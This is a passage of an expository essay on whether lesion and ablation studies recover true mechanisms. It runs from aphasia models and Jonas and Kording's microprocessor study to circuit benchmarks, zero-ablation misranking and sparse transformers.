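The scoring can also hide differences, because a classifier with five classes has to assign every answer to one of them, even if none fits well. A list of symptoms can reveal an unfamiliar combination, such as endless repetition without trouble finding words. But it depends on the rater recognising the same symptom in a transcript of halting speech and in a page of machine text.

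### A fairer test

Researchers could use a patient's answers to half of the naming pictures to search for a lesion that makes the model answer similarly. They would then keep that lesion unchanged and predict the patient's errors on the other half, followed by errors on repetition and comprehension tests. This would extend the work of Dell's group, who used naming to predict repetition. To be useful, the predictions would also have to be more accurate than ones based only on the severity of the patient's aphasia, because severe damage makes both patients and models worse at most things.

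The search needs a control. Researchers could divide the transcripts into two arbitrary groups, for example by the clinic that recorded them, and train a classifier to tell the groups apart. They could then search equally hard for lesions that make a model sound like one clinic's patients instead of the other's. If this succeeded as often as the search for Broca's aphasia, researchers could infer little about grammar or the brain from the original success.

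Identifying a particular type of aphasia depends as much on which abilities remain as on which are lost. A model with a Broca lesion should write shorter, less grammatical sentences on any subject but do much better at answering questions about what it has read. A Wernicke lesion should leave the model's sentences fluent but impair its understanding. Researchers would have to compare lesions that do similar damage overall, so that the contrast doesn't just reflect one model being more impaired.

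Reproducing formal errors probably requires a different kind of model. A model that processes and produces speech could confuse "cat" with "mat" because they sound alike, whereas a text model mostly represents them as different strings of letters. If lesions in a speech model produced as many formal errors as patients make, without the researchers having searched for them, that would support the naming study's explanation that LLaVA lacks a way to find words by their sound.

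## How well does lesioning work when the right answer is known?

Nobody fully understands a brain or a large language model, so it is hard to tell whether a lesion study of one has reached the right conclusion. But researchers can try the same reasoning on a system they already understand, such as an electronic circuit, and see whether it leads them to the real design.

### A circuit that stores one letter

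In *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (1991), Chater and Ganis lesioned a simple memory circuit of the kind computers use to store a single bit. Its two outputs stood for the letters "a" and "b". A control signal switched the circuit between two tasks. In the repetition task, it copied each letter of a sequence as it arrived. In the rehearsal task, it kept producing one letter and ignored any letters that came later.

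The lesions cut each wire and broke each of the seven logic gates, one at a time. Five lesions abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and 16 abolished both. Someone who didn't know the design could explain these results with one module for repetition, another for rehearsal, and a decision box that chooses between them. Damage to the decision box would account for the lesions that abolished both tasks.

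The circuit has no such modules. Some gates let the input in or keep it out, others hold the current letter by feeding the output back in a loop, and both tasks use both kinds. The double dissociation comes from cutting individual wires. One wire switches the stored letter to "b", and another switches it back to "a". With the second wire cut, the circuit gets stuck at the first "b" and fails at repetition. It can still rehearse either letter if it starts at "a", because it never has to switch back. If the feedback wire is cut instead, the circuit can't hold a letter but can still copy one while it is present.

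So the lesions did detect a real difference between changing a letter and holding one. As with Plaut's concrete and abstract words, it would be a mistake to name the parts after the tasks. After one lesion, the circuit produced the opposite of each letter during repetition and alternated endlessly between "a" and "b" during rehearsal. This was a warning sign, because the three boxes don't obviously explain it.

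One could object that in a circuit with seven gates every gate matters, whereas a brain has billions of neurons. A companion paper, Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, therefore described a network that spreads its work evenly over many units. The network computes a series of numbers:

*x*(*n* + 1) = λ × *x*(*n*) × (1 − *x*(*n* − 1))

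Plotting each number against the next gives a spiral if λ is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. Suppose the network draws spirals with λ = 1.95 and loops with λ = 2.05. Losing mostly excitatory connections might lower λ by 5%, which turns 2.05 into about 1.95, so the network can no longer draw loops. Losing mostly inhibitory connections might raise λ by 5%, so the network can no longer draw spirals.

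Every unit contributes to both tasks, and none is specialized for either. But the example puts both tasks very close to the threshold, so it shows what can happen, not how often. Ganis and Chater suggested also testing both tasks at once. This network can't draw a loop and a spiral together because it has only one λ, whereas two separate modules could.

### Lesions compared with what the units do

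Trained networks are closer to brains than logic circuits are, but nobody designs their hidden units, so researchers must first work out what the units do. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's copying task, which has a main rule and an exception. They recorded each hidden unit's activity for every input, then looked for features shared by the inputs that produced similar activity. They also removed the 16 hidden units one at a time.

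In the network described in detail, lesioning identified the units' roles almost correctly. Ten units each represented a single digit of the input, and removing them mostly harmed performance on the main rule. Three units represented the exceptional strings, and removing those harmed performance on the exception. The other three had no recognisable role, and removing them had little effect.

The agreement was less complete in networks that judged logical arguments. In one network, removing unit 5 caused 192 errors on arguments with "if … then" and none on arguments with "not both … and", although the unit's activity was tuned to both kinds. Unit 6 specialised in "not both … and" and may have made unit 5's contribution to those arguments unnecessary. An analysis of activity also can't rule out that the network made no use of unit 5's response to them.

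The type of unit mattered too. Medler and colleagues measured how selective each unit's activity was and compared this with the number of errors caused by removing it. In a network whose units respond most strongly to a medium input, selectivity accounted for 81% of the variation in errors. In a network with ordinary sigmoid units, it accounted for 13%, which could easily be due to chance with only nine units. Connectionist modellers have mostly used sigmoid units, so the better result comes from the less typical network.

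### When lesions and brain scans disagree

Neuroscientists often trust a conclusion more if lesions and brain scans both support it. In *Are imaging and lesioning convergent methods for assessing functional specialisation?*, Thomas, Purser and colleagues checked whether the two methods would agree about a network that produced past tenses. The network had a direct route from input to output and an indirect route through 20 hidden units. The direct route is good at learning a rule, so they expected regular verbs to depend more on it and irregular verbs more on the indirect route.

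Twelve copies of the network were trained on 508 verbs, and then half of the connections in one route were removed, ten times for each copy and route. The table gives the share of correct past tenses. The intact networks got all of them right.

| Verbs | Direct route damaged | Indirect route damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, like "walk" | 55.8% | 76.5% |
| Highly irregular, like "go" | 47.3% | 29.0% |

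The lesions supported the expected division of labour. To imitate a brain scan, Thomas and colleagues then measured how active each route was in the intact networks. They multiplied the activation of each unit by the size of its connections, ignoring whether the connections were excitatory or inhibitory, because the two are hard to distinguish in a scan. This measure suggested that the highly irregular verbs relied especially on the *direct* route.

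The scan was misleading because it added up activity over a whole route. Irregular verbs activated the direct route more than regular verbs did. In the indirect route, the two kinds of verb differed in which units they activated, but hardly in total activity. Comparing the patterns of activity revealed this difference.

Lesions also had a weakness, because a unit's bias still influences its activation when it receives no input. When Thomas and colleagues cut all the connections from the input, the network gave the same output for every verb. This output was closer to the past tenses of verbs like "go" than to regular past tenses, because the network had seen each of those verbs three times as often during training. Part of the harm from damaging the indirect route may therefore come from losing this bias rather than from losing a way of processing irregular verbs. Zero ablation of part of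 a language model also removes that part's constant output, so it can mislead in the same way.

### Transistors and video games

The best-known check used the MOS 6502, a microprocessor, versions of which ran early Apple and Atari machines. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors running the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They lesioned one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and counted a lesion as stopping a game if the processor never drew the game's first picture.

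| Games stopped by the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

Transistors make up simple parts such as adders, which any program can use, so no transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*. If losing a transistor stops only one game, that transistor probably belongs to an operation that this game uses before it displays its first picture and the others don't. Testing three different games would produce a different list of "game transistors". Someone reading function directly from the damage might mistakenly conclude that almost half the transistors do nothing and that 186 are devoted to a particular game.

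Recording transistor activity was no more reliable than lesioning. Some transistors switched at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed, but the five that Jonas and Kording show had no direct role in setting that brightness.

Jonas and Kording argue that a processor should be an easier case than a brain because it has fewer modules and only one type of transistor, and the experimenter can see and change everything. They therefore see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on a brain. They acknowledge the objection that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain, since engineers designed it, it behaves the same way every time, it lacks the brain's redundancy, and its transistors have far fewer inputs than neurons.

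The objection is a good reason not to generalise from the counts, since losing a single neuron in a brain or a language model would rarely stop everything. The objection is weaker against the main lesson, because an investigator can attribute the wrong function to a part whether or not the system has backups.

The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. Each game uses many of the processor's functions at once, so it is a poor test of any one of them. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would be much more informative if experimenters could control which instructions the processor was running, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Researchers who study language models can come closer to this level of control by using prompts that differ in only one respect.

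### Transformers with a known algorithm

Researchers can also translate an algorithm directly into a transformer's weights. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, did this with six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each model, with different weights and designs but the same algorithm. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so the models' answers revealed little about which algorithm they used.

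Sun and Toneva wanted to tell whether two models share an algorithm without describing it. They made new versions of each model by disturbing parts that supposedly don't matter, then compared the internal activity of all the versions. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high on similarity. Pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one model sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01.

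They then compared GPT-2 with Pythia, another family of language models, on the two-name task. The method separated the two families, as earlier circuit studies had. But those studies relied partly on ablation, so their agreement with the method is not a check against a known answer. The method also requires researchers to specify which parts belong to the circuit, and a mistake there could carry over into the result.

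The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) lets researchers compare methods on the same four tasks and five models. One half of the benchmark tests how well a method finds the parts and connections that matter for a task. In a competition based on the benchmark, entrants submitted circuits of several sizes or a score for every component (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The benchmark scores each method by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which favours methods that reproduce the model's behaviour with few parts.

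Methods that estimate each ablation's effect from gradients did well, as did methods that use optimisation to learn which parts to keep. Entrants in the later competition improved on these by combining several methods and dropping parts whose contributions were unstable.

The other half tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the digit carried in a sum. The best method was distributed alignment search, which is trained on examples of how the answer should change when the variable does. Sparse autoencoders, which split activity into many features without being given a target variable, did no better than individual neurons. Distributed alignment search had more information about the target, so the comparison doesn't show that it would be better at discovering a variable nobody had thought of.

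### When the score prefers the wrong circuit

A benchmark that scores circuits by faithfulness is only as good as that measure. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. It used four tasks in ordinary language models, for which earlier researchers had published circuits, and ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known mechanisms.

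They made alternative circuits of the same size for each task by swapping some of the original circuit's parts or connections for others. They tested each circuit on new prompts, replacing everything outside it by resampling. For most tasks, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model. For a task that asks for a year later than a given one, they measured how often the circuit's answer was later. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on this test. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the alternatives for the four ordinary tasks, for each way of ablating the rest of the model when calculating faithfulness.

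| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing a description of Python code | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the task with years, choosing between circuits by zero ablation was less accurate than a coin toss. When the choice was wrong, the chosen circuit's share of valid later years was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

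The comparison somewhat favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used it to decide which circuit was better. But resampling wasn't reliable either. Many of the altered circuits were easy to tell apart, and when the candidates came from four real search methods, resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs.

The InterpBench models allow a stricter test because the right circuit is known. That circuit gave the same answers as the whole model at least 97% of the time. But in one of these models, zero ablation ranked an altered circuit above the right one in 71.7% of comparisons, and those altered circuits were worse by 61 points on average. Resampling made this mistake in 1.1% of comparisons and mean ablation in none.

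Geng and colleagues think this happens because ablating everything else changes the input to the parts that remain. If part of the right circuit needs a constant input from outside the circuit, like the 5 in the earlier example, zero ablation will stop that part working. A wrong circuit that doesn't need this input can then score higher. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 misrankings, which supports this explanation. But Geng and colleagues chose these 100 because they were persistent, so we can't infer that the same repair would fix 96% of all misrankings.

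They also use behaviour to judge which circuit is better, so a circuit could match every answer and still differ from the mechanism the model uses.

### Several right answers

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, so an imperfect search could not have affected the result. They found that several circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't help, because several algorithms fitted the same network and one algorithm fitted different parts of its activity.

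The same logic gate can be described as computing two different functions. Suppose its output is high only when both inputs are high. If "high" means true, the gate computes AND. If "low" means true, the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR. No lesion can distinguish between these descriptions, because both predict the same behavior under any damage.

Two different circuits are a more serious problem, because they make different predictions about which parts the network needs. Sometimes both are right, as when a network has two ways of producing an answer. Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each change a real language model's answer. Tiny networks on tiny tasks may still exaggerate the problem. Many explanations can fit a function of a few true-or-false inputs, and a larger range of inputs would rule some of them out. Méloux and colleagues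 point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria.

Even when researchers know the exact rules of a task, their conclusions about a model's circuit can depend on how they measure it. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step of short proofs generated by fixed rules. They asked whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero used the same circuit. A comparison of each model's ten highest-ranked attention heads suggested that they largely did. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, sometimes close to chance.

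### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model whose circuits should be easier to find than those in an ordinary model. In November 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then interact with only a few others, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

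They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model was fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

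One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. It has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections. An early layer produces one signal that indicates an opening quotation mark of either type and another that indicates which type it is. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

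Another circuit, with seven nodes and four connections, determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02, which could look like no nesting. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the explanation predicted an error that nobody had used to find the circuit.

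Gao and colleagues don't expect their method to produce or fully explain the most capable models, because the models it produces need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. They had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. They worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

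Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activity of neurons instead of the number of connections. Their five-layer model from October 2026 was trained on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any token. For a sentence about a hungry boy who "went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of this probability when all but 11 neurons were set to zero, and 20% when only those 11 were set to zero. Of 15 other sentences, 14 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept 95% or more of the original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

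The mechanism is larger than these numbers suggest. The circuits include only feed-forward neurons, not the attention heads that carry information between words, and each circuit explains one prediction for one sentence. Other neurons also provided some support for "eat", as the surviving 20% shows.

The testbed is more useful for checking methods that look for features, because the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream is known exactly. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct one layer's output, and a transcoder to predict that output from the layer's input. The transcoder's features were closer to the real vectors (average cosine similarity 0.71, against 0.47 for the autoencoder's), so reconstructing activity accurately was not enough to recover the parts that produced it. The researchers caution that the model is too small to represent abstract reasoning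 or much knowledge of the world.

### How much of this carries over?

Failure on a known system is stronger evidence than success. If zero ablation scores the wrong circuit above the right one in a small model with a known mechanism, we have little reason to trust it more in a model with billions of weights. A method may succeed on the small model because that model lacks the features that make large ones difficult to analyze.

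Sparse training is designed to remove some of those difficulties. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer, with an eighth as many neurons, to imitate one of their sparse layers. A typical neuron in the ordinary layer combined the work of about 150 sparse neurons, so ablating it would disturb many unrelated functions. Large models may be less mixed, if Cammarata is right that most of their neurons have one main function. But they also have backup heads and layers that correct one another, which a compiled model has only if someone builds them in.

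Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment with colons in Python code had a weaker effect. The ordinary model evidently contains something that corresponds to these signals. However, the training had rewarded the sparse model for matching the ordinary one, and the researchers chose both signals by hand.

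A harder test would be to plant a known mechanism in a large ordinary model, together with a backup that becomes active only when the main mechanism fails. Researchers who didn't know where either was would then try to find both by ablation and predict how the model would behave on new text after losing each one. If they succeeded, their method would deserve more trust than one that has worked only on models designed to be easy to read.
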